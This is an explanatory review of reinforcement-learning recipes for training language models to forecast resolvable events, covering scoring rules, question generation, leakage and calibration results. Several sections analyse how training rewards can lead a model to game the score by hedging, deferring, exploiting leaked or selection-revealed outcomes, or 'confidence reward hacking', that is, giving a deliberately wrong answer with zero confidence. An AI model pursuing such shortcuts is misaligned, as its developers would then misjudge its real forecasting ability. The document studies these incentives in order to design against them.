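# Incentives to defer commitment when language models are trained on resolvable forecasts

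## Forecasting questions, scoring rules and the possible shortcuts

Judgmental forecasting means assigning probabilities to events whose outcomes are not yet known, such as whether a government will lift a tariff or who will win an election. People have long done this in tournaments and on websites that keep score, and language models now do it too. Because the outcomes eventually become public, developers can also use them to train the models. They ask a model a question, and compute a reward from the probability it gives and the actual outcome.

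This spares developers from having to judge whether the model's reasoning was good. It also means that the reward depends on the number the model states, not on how the model reached it. A model can score well by weighing the evidence carefully. Depending on the training setup, it might also gain by staying near 50%, by waiting until the answer is nearly obvious, by inferring something about the answer from the fact that the question was asked, or by reading a page written after the event. A little algebra is often enough to show whether a setup rewards these shortcuts, but finding out whether models learn them takes experiments.

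### The life of a question

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case, in which the question was whether the Trump administration would officially announce before March 1, 2026 that it was suspending or ending its 50% tariffs on Indian goods.

A forecasting question on a public platform has an open date, when forecasting starts, and a close date, when it ends. It also has resolution criteria, which the forecasting site Metaculus compares to a legal contract because two careful readers should agree on what would count as a Yes. The question resolves when events settle the outcome and a scorer can grade the forecast. Instead of resolving a question, Metaculus marks it Ambiguous if nobody can establish what happened, or annuls it if one of its assumptions fails. It doesn't score either kind.

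The forecaster answers as of the forecast date, using only information available by then. For the tariff question, that date was January 15, 2026, so the model received news articles published up to that day. In *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) write the general requirement as a probability conditional on the information available at time t, where t comes before resolution.

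On February 2, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cuts India Tariffs in Deal He Links to Russian Oil* (2026), Trump said on social media that the basic levy on Indian goods would fall from 25% to 18%, and officials said that a second, punitive 25% duty would also be removed. The executive order removing the punitive duty, the White House's *Modifying Duties to Address Threats to the United States* (2026), followed on February 6. On an ordinary reading, the question had resolved Yes more than three weeks before its deadline. The comparison with a contract is fair because the exact resolution date, February 2 or February 6, depends on what the criteria accept as an official announcement.

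If the administration had done nothing, the question would have stayed open until March 1, because it could not resolve No until the deadline passed. Any deadline question, meaning one of the form "Will X happen before date D?", can resolve Yes on any day before D but can resolve No only at D.

The tariff forecast was also a backtest, in which the model answered from a past standpoint about an event whose outcome the developers could already look up. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) say the gold standard is to ask a forecaster unresolved questions and score the answers once the events resolve. That can take months or years, whereas a backtest gives results at once. The incentive to backtest is even stronger in training, which needs outcomes in bulk. Turtel and colleagues, for example, trained on 7,076 resolved questions with horizons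 of 7 to 90 days. However, *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a live training system that rewards forecasts as real outcomes come in.

The drawback of backtesting is that the answer already exists, and it may be on a web page, in the developers' files, or in the text on which the model originally trained. Developers rely on the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data is supposed to end, but Paleka and colleagues warn that a stated cutoff does not guarantee that the data contains nothing later.

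### Scores under which honesty pays

The worry that forecasters will play to the score long predates language models. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, observed that a weather forecaster may resort to "hedging" or "playing the system", since it is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect the score than to predict the weather. He wanted a score that would not push the forecaster in any undesirable direction.

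A scoring rule can look reasonable and still reward dishonest forecasts. Suppose a forecaster's score is the probability they gave to whatever happened. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* applies this rule to the question of whether a fair die will show a six. The honest answer, about 17%, earns 0.72 on average. An answer of 5% earns 0.80, and 0% earns the most, so the rule rewards forecasters for exaggerating.

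A proper scoring rule prevents this. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the true probability, and the rule is strictly proper if no other report does equally well. For a score S where higher is better, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, write the condition as E[S(q, Y)] ≥ E[S(p, Y)], where Y is the outcome, drawn with true probabilities q, and p is any report. Equality holds only when p = q.

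The Brier score, in the form now common for yes-or-no questions, is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability of Yes and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. (Brier's original version added up the squared errors for both outcomes, so it ran from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1.) The proof that it is strictly proper takes three lines. With probability q the event happens and the forecaster pays (p − 1)²; with probability 1 − q it does not, and the forecaster pays p². The expected cost is

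q(p − 1)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q

Adding and subtracting q², as *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) does, gives

expected Brier score = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecaster cannot control q(1 − q), which is the penalty due to the event's unpredictability and peaks at 0.25 when q is one half. The other term, (p − q)², is the penalty for reporting something other than q, and it is zero only when the report is honest.

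The logarithmic score, or log score, is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It is zero for a perfect forecast and negative otherwise, so higher is better. Its expected value is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). The slope in p is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is positive when p is below q and negative when p is above it. The expected score therefore peaks at p = q, so the log score is strictly proper too.

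Here are both scores for an event whose true probability is 80%:

| Report | Brier if Yes | Brier if No | Expected Brier | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.20 | −0.59 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 | −0.50 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.17 | −0.54 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.196 | −0.93 |

A forecaster who honestly reports 80% receives an average penalty of 0.16, while retreating to 60% raises it to 0.20. The event fails to happen one time in five, and in those cases the cautious forecast does better, with a penalty of 0.36 against 0.64 for the honest one. The advantage of honesty therefore shows up only over many questions.

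The Brier score penalizes slightly dishonest forecasts very little. Because the penalty is a square, reporting a probability ten points away from one's actual belief adds only 0.01 to the expected penalty, as *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) notes, and a five-point difference adds 0.0025. The log score treats small differences similarly but penalizes extreme errors far more. In an example from Metaculus, a forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if right and loses 2.3 if wrong.

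### Honest uncertainty, hedging and calibration

Hedging means stating a probability closer to 50% (or, with several possible outcomes, closer to an even spread) than the forecaster's evidence supports. Low confidence early on therefore does not prove that a model is hedging, and neither does a poor score. For example, the evidence about an event a year away may support a probability of exactly 55%. A model that answers 55% is then not hedging, even though its expected Brier score is 0.2475, barely better than the 0.25 that anyone can get by always answering 50%.

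Ye and colleagues split the shortfall into two gaps. The information gap is the distance between the probability that all the material available at the forecast date would support and the probability that the material the model found would support. It arises when the model does not search well enough. The reporting gap is the distance between that second probability and the one the model reported, and it includes hedging. Ye and colleagues prove that, with no leaked outcomes, maximizing a strictly proper score amounts to minimizing the expected sum of the two gaps. Nobody directly observes the probabilities the evidence supports, so on a single question an outsider cannot tell whether the model is hedging or is actually uncertain.

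An outsider can detect hedging better over many questions by checking calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Events given a 70% probability should happen about 70% of the time. If a model regularly gives 60% when its evidence supports 80%, about 80% of those events will happen, which reveals the hedge.

Good calibration is still weak evidence of good forecasting. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals, with a separate question about whether each will become pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but provides no information about who is more likely to win. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the rest. The second forecaster is less well calibrated, since one in five of the cardinals given 10% won, but is clearly more useful.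 The Brier score does rank the second forecaster above the first, with a lower average of 0.0085 against 0.0099.

*Calibration in Context* (2026) expresses the average Brier score as miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty. Discrimination measures how far the forecasts separate events that happen from those that do not, and uncertainty depends only on how common the events are. Someone who always states the overall frequency has no miscalibration and no discrimination. Anyone checking whether a trained model has learned to forecast therefore has to look at both miscalibration and discrimination, because a model can become better calibrated while learning little about which events will occur.

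### From score to training

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, each answer receives a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. A common method for language models is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same prompt. Suppose a model answers the tariff question four times, with 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and the reward is the negative of the Brier score. The outcome was Yes, so the rewards are −0.64, −0.36, −0.16 and −0.04, with a mean of −0.30. GRPO makes the two answers with rewards above the mean more likely and the other two less likely. Standard GRPO also divides each reward's difference from the mean by the spread of the rewards, but Turtel and colleagues omit this step to preserve the scoring rule's incentives.

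On any one question, then, the most confident answer on the right side scores best, even if the honest probability was 60%. Honest probabilities score best only across many questions, where overconfident answers are sometimes wrong and lose heavily. The update is the same whether the 80% came from careful reading, luck or an article dated February 7.

### Four shortcuts

Any forecaster can hedge, since it controls the number it reports. Under a proper score at a fixed forecast date, however, it has no incentive to do so, because reporting a number other than its actual belief only adds (p − q)² to its expected loss. If training does push a model towards 50%, the cause must be something other than the score itself, such as an extra term in the reward or the way the algorithm rescales the reward.

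A forecaster defers by withholding a forecast, or giving an uninformative one, until later evidence has made the question easier. A proper scoring rule doesn't prevent this, because it only makes honesty the best policy on a given date. An honest forecaster at 55% has an expected Brier penalty of 0.2475, which falls to 0.0475 if the forecaster waits until a month before the deadline and is by then at 95%. A model that can choose when to answer, and loses nothing by waiting, therefore has a reason to wait. The models that Turtel and colleagues trained had no such choice, because they had to answer once, on a date the developers picked.

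A model can exploit the time of resolution without any late evidence if it knows something about how developers select or weight questions. If a developer assembled a dataset on February 15, 2026, and kept only questions that had already resolved, the tariff question could appear in it only as a Yes, because a No was impossible before March 1. A model that knew this selection rule could answer 99% without any information about India. This is logical leakage, where the answer follows from the question's having been selected or having already resolved. Dates can also reveal the answer, so collingray's *forecasting*, a public dataset of Metaculus and Manifold questions, lists only scheduled close dates, even for questions that closed early.

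The remaining shortcut is to use leaked information. Temporal leakage occurs when information from after the forecast date reaches the forecaster. Xu and colleagues distinguish leakage through the inputs, such as a search result with a wrong date, from leakage through the model's parameters, which happens when the original training data already contained the outcome. Proper scoring rules don't protect against either kind, because a model that has seen the answer can score well by honestly reporting what it has reason to believe, even though it isn't forecasting.

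In each case, the model may not learn the behaviour that the incentive favours. GRPO compares sampled answers to the same prompt, so it can reinforce a shortcut only when some of those answers use it and others don't. Training is also finite and noisy. Turtel and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B under five strictly proper scoring rules. Honest reporting is optimal under all five, but knowing this was not enough to predict what the models would learn. The average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies was 0.110 before training, 0.043 after training on the log score, and 0.095 after training on a rule that concentrates on forecasts near 50%. The main comparison used one training run per rule, so part of the difference may be due to chance.

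Paleka and colleagues argue that models could have exploited the shortcuts they found in forecasting benchmarks, but they say they have no proof that the published results would have been lower without those shortcuts.

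## How language models are trained to forecast

To train a forecaster, a developer needs questions with known outcomes, a forecast date for each question, evidence from before that date, and a rule that turns the model's answer into a reward. Published recipes differ in all of these and in the shortcuts they allow.

### From picking good forecasts to rewarding them

An early method used outcomes only to pick training examples. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), Halawi, Zhang and colleagues had a model produce several pieces of reasoning about each question, each ending in a forecast. They then selected the reasoning whose forecasts had the best Brier scores and fine-tuned a model to imitate it (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026, *Future-as-Label*). *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports that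 the selected reasoning had led to better scores than the prediction market's aggregate forecast.

A model that only imitates good forecasts gets no information about bad ones. In early 2025, Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger trained models on both in *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*. They had a model generate pairs of forecasts with reasoning, ranked the forecasts in each pair by distance from the outcome, and trained on the rankings with Direct Preference Optimization, a method that makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Accuracy improved for both models they tried, each with about 14 billion parameters.

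A ranking ignores how much better one forecast was than the other, which creates an incentive to exaggerate. Suppose an event has a true probability of 60%, and a ranking compares forecasts of 60% and 95%. The 95% forecast is closer to the outcome whenever the event happens, so it wins six comparisons in ten, even though its expected Brier penalty is 0.36, against 0.24 for the 60% forecast. The incentive follows from the ranking method and doesn't show that the trained models exaggerated.

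By May 2025 the same group was using the score itself as the reward. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet real money on events. For each question they drew one forecast date at random between its opening and scheduled close. The model read the question and news headlines from before that date, supplied by a search service, and stated a probability. Its reward was the negative of the Brier score.

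Turtel and colleagues trained the model on each question once, in chronological order. They avoided a second pass because it led to severe overfitting. The model had already received rewards that depended on the answers, so it could learn those answers. Of the several training algorithms they compared on these questions, ReMax produced the most accurate model. ReMax compares each reward with a learned baseline instead of a group average. They then repeated the training with another 100,000 questions generated by a language model.

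Turtel and colleagues checked their test set for leaks by having OpenAI's o3 model look for headlines containing information that nobody should have had on the forecast date, and they dropped the affected questions. They mention no such screening of the training prompts, so a headline with the wrong date could have stayed in one.

Choosing the date at random may also let the headlines reveal the answer. For the tariff question, a random draw could have given February 20, after Trump's announcement but before the deadline. The headlines would then have contained the answer even if they were all dated correctly. Turtel and colleagues don't mention a rule against drawing a date after a question has resolved early.

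### Questions written from the news

People write a limited number of questions for prediction markets, and they favour subjects such as US politics and cryptocurrency prices. Developers therefore use language models to write questions from news articles, in one of two ways.

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues had a model write yes-or-no questions about what might happen after a chosen date, using only news articles published up to that date. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then read later articles to establish what had happened, and the researchers discarded questions that it could not resolve with high confidence. This gave them 5,120 training examples with forecast dates from July 2024 to January 2025. The forecaster, Qwen3-32B, received only material from before the forecast date, and its reward was the log score. They restricted its probabilities to between 0.1% and 99.9%,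 because the log score is minus infinity when the forecaster gives the actual outcome a probability of 0%.

Chandak and colleagues used a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to write forecasting questions from articles that already contained the answers. It wrote up to three questions per article, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by July 17, 2025. The answers were usually names or places, which they preferred to yes-or-no answers because names are much harder to guess. A model can get a yes-or-no question right half the time with bad reasoning, and training then reinforces that reasoning. About 248,000 articles yielded 745,000 questions, of which about 52,000 remained after filtering.

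Writing a question from its answer makes it easy to give the answer away. More than 40% of the questions that Chandak and colleagues had selected still contained the answer word for word, although they had told the model not to include it. They had another model rewrite those passages, which fixed about 90% of the cases, then searched for the answer's exact text to find and remove the rest.

They also trained Qwen3-8B on 30,000 uncleaned questions, which made it worse at forecasting. Training it on 30,000 questions without the leaks made it better, and training it on 10,000 questions with all the filters applied gave better results still. Chandak and colleagues suggest that the model trained on leaky questions may have learned shortcuts. This is plausible, because looking for the answer in the question doesn't help when the answer isn't there. However, the comparison shows only that performance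 fell, not what the model had learned.

Questions written forwards avoid this leak if the model writing them has no information about the outcome. But they require a separate step to find the outcome, and mistakes in that step add noise to the reward.

The two approaches also set the forecast date differently. *Future-as-Label* sets the date first and derives the question from it. Chandak and colleagues started from the resolution date and supplied only articles published at least a month earlier, which they took from monthly snapshots of news sites. During training, the prompt contained between zero and five relevant passages, chosen at random, so that the model would learn to handle different amounts of evidence.

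The one-month gap protects against errors of up to a month in the resolution date. Chandak and colleagues set the resolution date to the date their question-writing model proposed or the article's publication date, whichever came first. If a newspaper reported an event more than a month late, an earlier article with the answer could still have entered the prompt. For the test questions, they used a model with web search to find the earliest date on which the answer was available. They did not do this for the training questions because of the cost.

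### What the forecast is scored against

An open-ended question needs a slightly different reward, since the model gives both an answer and a probability q that the answer is right. Chandak and colleagues adapted the Brier score so that a correct answer earns 1 − (q − 1)² and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has a true probability a of being right, the expected reward is

a(2q − q²) − (1 − a)q² = 2aq − q²

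The average reward is highest when q = a, so it is still best to report q honestly, which earns a² on average. But a² is tiny for hard questions. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns at most 0.01 on average, while answering "Unknown" with a stated probability of zero earns zero. A model trained on this reward alone answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence on about 40% of questions.

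Chandak and colleagues fixed this by adding one point for a correct answer, whatever the stated probability. The expected reward becomes a + 2aq − q², which still peaks at q = a, but the 10% guess is now worth 0.11 instead of 0.01. "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers. On the validation set, the model was more accurate than the one trained on the Brier reward alone, and its Brier score was equally good. Under the original reward, a real guess could already earn more than "Unknown", but so little more that training gave the model almost no reason to try one.

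A more general difficulty is that outcomes are noisy. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, used school arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75 to test how much this matters. Levy rewarded one copy of a small model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, based on the correct answer. For another copy, Levy replaced the answer with a random outcome, so a problem with the answer 60 had a 60% chance of counting as 100 and otherwise counted as 0. Levy rewarded a third copy only for using the right format.

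After 512 examples, the model with the true answers was right about 75% of the time. The model with random outcomes averaged about 65% over several runs, slightly below the model that got no feedback on its answers, which scored about 67.5%. Levy concluded that the noise was usually harmful. But the test was small, and in a note added in October 2026, Levy regretted dividing rewards by their spread, which later research linked to poor calibration. *Future-as-Label* and the Polymarket experiment show that models can learn from outcomes when they are trained on thousands of questions.

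Levy's main recipe trains the model on market prices instead of outcomes. It rewards the model for matching the current price on the 512 Polymarket questions with the most trading. The reward is the expected log score with the market price in place of the true probability, so it is highest when the model reports that price. Even then, the reward is negative unless that price is 0% or 100%. For a market at 50%, the best possible reward is −0.69.

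The 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged −1.66 before training and −0.42 by the end. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model without this training, averaged −0.62. Models with 3 and 7 billion parameters ended at about the same level as the smallest one. Levy attributes this to the short news summaries in the prompts, which gave all the models the same limited information. When Levy supplied longer summaries, Claude improved much more than the small trained models.

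A reward based on market prices is less noisy than one based on outcomes, and it is available before events resolve. But it teaches the model to agree with the market even when the market is wrong. The relevant leak is also different, because a model can now score well if the price appears in its prompt. Levy later found the exact price, or a figure close to it, in 8 of 1,024 summaries. Levy calculated that the four of these used in the main experiment could have changed the gap between any two models by at most 0.039, well below the trained models' lead over Claude.

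In one of Levy's examples, the forecasting question was whether the ceasefire between Israel and Iran would break by July 11, 2025, but the summary was dated October 6. The summary wrongly gave the answer as Yes, and the model answered 100% while the market stood at 0.6%. Levy correctly points out that this isn't temporal leakage, since the forecast date was also October 6. But the deadline had passed almost three months earlier, so the question tested reading comprehension rather than forecasting.

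In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) argue that outcomes are a poor guide to the quality of reasoning, which is another objection to outcome rewards. They checked 150 forecasts by advanced models on 30 live Polymarket questions for errors such as overstated evidence. Forecasts with errors turned out right about as often as forecasts without them, so an outcome reward would have reinforced both alike. But this could also mean that these errors don't matter much for forecasting, and 30 questions are too few to tell.

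Their own reward does not depend on the outcome. Another language model, GLM-5.2, grades each stage of the forecaster's work on fifteen criteria, which cover its searches, use of evidence, inferences, probabilities and record of earlier findings. The reward is the average grade, or −1 if the grader finds a serious violation such as an invented fact or a leaked outcome. A model therefore gains nothing directly from knowing the answer, but it has an incentive to produce whatever the grader scores highly, which may or may not be good forecasting.

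### Who gathers the evidence

In most of these recipes, the developers collect the evidence before training begins. *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a March 2026 guest post for Thinking Machines by the forecasting company Mantic, describes an elaborate version. Mantic generated about 10,000 questions of the form "Will this event happen before this date?" and had research agents investigate each one. It stored their findings as fixed prompts and trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on them with a reward based on the Brier score.

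Mantic's model describes several scenarios, gives each a weight, and specifies when the event would be likely to happen in each. Together these form a mixture model, a probability distribution built from several simpler ones, and the forecast is calculated from it. For the tariff question, a model might give a 40% weight to a scenario where talks are close to success, with a 75% chance of a deal before March 1, and a 60% weight to a stalemate, with a 10% chance. The forecast would then be 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 36%.

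The model thus has to account for when an event might happen, but it cannot choose when to make the forecast. Since the reward depends only on the probability that the event happens by the deadline, training gives no direct feedback on the rest of the distribution over dates. Two models that both gave a deal a 36% probability would receive the same reward, even if one placed it in late January and the other in late February.

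Mantic also trained a version without the research or the tools for building mixture models. Training raised its score on Metaculus' baseline measure by 3 points, compared with 7 for the full version. Because Mantic removed the research and the tools together, the comparison can't establish how much of the difference is due to research alone. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless cites it as evidence that research accounts for most of the gain from training.

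A fixed prompt limits what a model can learn, because better reasoning cannot recover a fact the researchers did not collect. Levy tried to address this by letting models look up Wikipedia articles as they stood before the forecast date. The models could choose what to read and make up to five requests per question. The questions came from Manifold and Metaculus, and the reward depended on how each question resolved.

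This experiment failed. The models consistently ended up answering 50% to every question, for a Brier score of 0.25. Ignoring the evidence in this way fits the definition of hedging, but the scoring rule gave no incentive for it. If only a third of the questions resolved Yes, for example, always answering 33% would score 0.22. Levy suspects that outcomes were too noisy for training at this scale, and dividing rewards by their spread may also have contributed.

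Afifi and colleagues had more success with a similar idea. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 2,113 Polymarket questions with a reward of one minus the Brier score, and withheld the market price. The model can make up to three web searches per question, open pages, and retrieve financial data. They set the forecast date between 7 and 90 days before resolution and used filters meant to remove anything published after it.

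Training reduced the model's calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128. The model also searched less, making 2.25 attempts per question instead of 3.8. Afifi and colleagues attribute this to discipline, because the trained model repeats fewer failed searches. It may instead have learned that searching seldom helped. In one of their examples, the filter rejected two pages that the model tried to open, and the model relied instead on general knowledge about relations between the United States and Iran.

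The trained model's Brier score on the test questions was 0.254, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256. Both did slightly worse than the 0.25 that always answering 50% would have scored. Afifi and colleagues made the questions hard by leaving out those where the market was already below 10% or above 90%, but market prices still scored 0.189. The experiment shows that training can improve calibration and change how a model searches, but it is much weaker evidence that the model learned to find information that predicts the outcome.

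Chai and colleagues let their model search the live web. After following a line of inquiry, the model can summarize its evidence, current probabilities and remaining questions, then continue from that summary alone. The model itself decides when further research is unlikely to change the forecast. Other recent systems change the timing of questions as well. AlphaBet, by Ye and colleagues, and the training environment of Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast-Dojo*, both use several forecast dates per event. *FutureWorld* uses events that have not yet happened.

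### How much the forecasts improved

Most of the recipes produced clear gains on their own tests:

| Recipe | Model | Test questions | Before training | After training | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning* | DeepSeek-R1 14B | 1,265 from Polymarket | Brier 0.215 | 0.190 | Market price: 0.151 |
| Turtel and colleagues, *Future-as-Label* | Qwen3-32B | 293 from Metaculus | Brier 0.247 | 0.179 | Qwen3-235B, untrained: 0.211 |
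| Thinking Machines (Mantic) | gpt-oss-120b | Metaculus tournament, second quarter of 2025 | Baseline score 38.6 | 45.8 | Always answering 18.8%: 22.3 |
| Chai and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 126 from Polymarket | Brier 0.221 | 0.147 | Market price: 0.134 |

The baseline score is a rescaled log score on which always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect forecasts score 100. Mantic's improvement means that the geometric mean of the probabilities its model gave to the actual outcomes rose from about 65% to 69%. This put the model slightly ahead of Gemini 3 Pro.

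The rows aren't a ranking, because each test used different questions and gave the models different evidence. Xu and colleagues decline to rank results across papers, partly because an audit of 12 benchmark papers found large gaps in what the papers disclosed.

The figures also reflect more than the effect of reinforcement learning. Turtel and colleagues' 0.190 comes from combining seven forecasts by a model trained on the larger set of 110,000 questions. Their best model trained on the original 10,000 questions scored 0.199. For Chai and colleagues, the system of summaries alone reduced the Brier score from 0.221 to 0.193. Teaching the model by example to use the system reduced the score to 0.162, and reinforcement learning then reduced it to 0.147.

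Part of the improvement is better calibration. In *Future-as-Label*, the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies fell from 0.218 to 0.104 on the Metaculus questions. The untrained model's Brier score of 0.247 was hardly better than always saying 50%, so correcting its confidence alone could have improved the score a lot. Turtel and colleagues don't report a score for always stating the overall frequency, which would help show how much the model had learned about individual events. Mantic reports this baseline, and its model did much better than that even before training.

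Open-ended questions provide the best evidence that training improved more than the model's confidence estimates, because a model can't come up with the right answer just by adjusting its probabilities. On a test set of 302 such questions from May to August 2025, the 8-billion-parameter model that Chandak and colleagues trained had a better Brier score than gpt-oss-120b. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same training data, its accuracy rose by 25 percentage points.

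Mantic's result needs more caution because its training questions run from August 2024 to December 2025, while its test covers the second quarter of 2025. Some training prompts may therefore have contained news from after the test events, and the model could have learned facts about those events. The effect may be small, since a single score per answer is an inefficient way to teach facts, but Mantic doesn't report results for a model trained only on questions from before the test period.

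Fewer results come from questions that were still open when the forecast was made. *Future-as-Label* and the experiments by Mantic and Afifi and colleagues all used backtests, while Chai and colleagues tested their models on live questions. *AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say* (2026) reports that, as of May 2026, professional forecasters still beat individual AI systems on Metaculus's live questions, and that most claims that AI equals the best humans relied on backtests.

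### What the recipes leave to the model

A model can learn a shortcut only if some decision of its own leads to it. These are the decisions that each recipe leaves open:

| Recipe | Probability | What to search for or read | Forecast date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning* | Yes | No: headlines supplied | No: drawn at random |
| Turtel and colleagues, *Future-as-Label* | Yes | No: earlier news supplied | No: set before the question was written |
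| Chandak and colleagues | Yes, and the answer itself | No: up to five passages supplied | No: evidence stops a month before resolution |
| Thinking Machines (Mantic) | Yes, through a distribution over event times | No: stored research | No: set before training |
| Levy, market prices | Yes | No: summary supplied | No: day the summary and price were collected |
| Levy, Wikipedia | Yes | Yes: up to five requests | No: set by the question |
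| Afifi and colleagues | Yes | Yes: up to three searches, plus pages and data | No: 7 to 90 days before resolution |
| Chai and colleagues | Yes | Yes, and when to stop | No: when the question is put |
| Ye and colleagues, AlphaBet | Yes | Yes | No: several dates per event |

None of these models chooses its forecast date. When each question also has only one date, the model can't learn to wait, because GRPO reinforces whatever distinguishes the better answers to a prompt from the worse ones, and every answer has the same date. Answering 50% doesn't postpone the forecast either, because the model has no later chance to make one.

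A model that can search still can't defer its forecast if it must answer in the same session. It may learn to search for longer or to stop sooner, but neither amounts to deferral. In a backtest, the forecast date stays the same however many pages the model reads. On live questions, a long search takes some real time, but usually far too little for the event to resolve.

Models can still hedge under every training method. Levy's Wikipedia experiment shows that training can produce a model that always forecasts 50%, even when better forecasts would receive a higher reward.

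Leaks can also occur even when the model can't search. Suppose an article about the tariff deal carries the wrong date, so the developers include it in the prompt for January 15. Two of four sampled answers rely on the article and give a probability of 95%, while the other two disregard it and give 50%. The outcome is Yes, so the rewards are −0.0025 for the 95% answers and −0.25 for the 50% answers, and GRPO makes the model more likely to rely on the article.

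## How rewards move stated probabilities towards or away from 50%

A leaked article gives a model good reason to state an extreme probability. If the evidence contains no leaks and the forecast date is fixed, the model controls only the probability it states, and a strictly proper score gives it no incentive to hedge or exaggerate. But any of three other parts of training can make a dishonest probability receive a higher reward than an honest one. Developers must choose how to handle responses with no usable answer, they record some outcomes wrongly, and the algorithm may rescale the rewards before using them.

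### Missing answers

Language models sometimes fail to state a probability, or state it in a form that the developers' software can't read. Training needs a reward for every answer, so developers assign these failures a fixed penalty. If the penalty is too small, a model could get a higher reward by not stating a probability on hard questions.

In their Polymarket experiment, Turtel and colleagues set the penalty for a missing forecast at 1.0 during training, the worst possible Brier score. When they evaluated the finished models, they reduced it to 0.25, the same as for answering 50%.

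Even the lighter penalty for silence, 0.25, gives a well-calibrated forecaster no reason to stay silent. The forecaster's expected penalty for honestly reporting a belief of q is q(1 − q), which equals 0.25 at 50% and is lower at any other belief.

If an overconfident model forecasts 95% for events that happen 60% of the time, its expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.35², or about 0.36, so it would score better by giving no forecast. Forecasting 60% would score better still, but the model might learn to abstain first. A penalty of 1.0 for abstaining removes this incentive, because no valid forecast can score worse.

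Later experiments also penalized missing answers heavily. In their comparison of five scoring rules, Turtel and colleagues set the penalty at 1 for the Brier score and 8 for the log score, which penalized the worst valid forecast by about 6.9. Each trained model failed to answer at most 0.27% of the time. In AlphaBet, Ye and colleagues gave missing answers the worst possible score and added a penalty for bad formatting. They prove that the formatting penalty doesn't change which forecasts are best, provided the model can follow the formatting rules without forecasting worse.

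A model can in effect abstain from an open-ended question by giving an answer it expects to be wrong and stating a probability of zero. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, and every answer, right or wrong, loses k times its Brier penalty. A model that has a probability a of being right and reports it honestly earns a − ka(1 − a) on average. With k = 2, a guess with a 25% chance of being right earns −0.125 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer earns zero. Tan and colleagues show that the incentive to answer wrongly disappears when k is at most 1.

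*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) proposes k = 1. Chandak and colleagues used this reward, and their model still often answered "Unknown", so removing the incentive to defer doesn't guarantee that a model will guess.

### Wrong outcomes

Developers sometimes record a Yes as a No, or the reverse. Suppose this happens at random to 3% of questions. An event with a true probability of 99% will then appear in the data as a Yes with probability 0.99 × 0.97 + 0.01 × 0.03, or about 96%. The reward depends on the recorded outcome, so the best report is 96%. In general, if the error rate is η and the true probability is p, the best report is

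η + (1 − 2η)p

which is the probability that Paleka and colleagues derive for a recorded Yes. A forecast of 50% stays where it is, 80% becomes 78%, and 1% becomes 4%. The model learns to hedge, mostly on the questions where it should be most confident.

The strength of this incentive depends on the scoring rule. Suppose 3% of outcomes are recorded incorrectly and a model believes an event is 99% likely. Reporting 99% instead of 96% adds less than 0.001 to the expected Brier penalty but about 0.025 to the expected log penalty. Training on the log score therefore creates a much stronger incentive to report 96%.

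Paleka and colleagues also consider a cruder strategy of reporting honestly but never going beyond certain limits. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100% and 3% of outcomes are recorded wrongly, the best limits under the log score are 5.7% and 94.3%. These limits reduce the average penalty only from 0.530 to 0.528, because few questions lie near the extremes. Paleka and colleagues do not test whether training teaches models either strategy.

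An error rate of 3% is realistic. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1–5% for questions that a language model resolved using web search, and note that Polymarket has repeatedly resolved questions wrongly or controversially. If the true probability is 99%, the best forecast to report is 98% at an error rate of 1% and 94% at an error rate of 5%.

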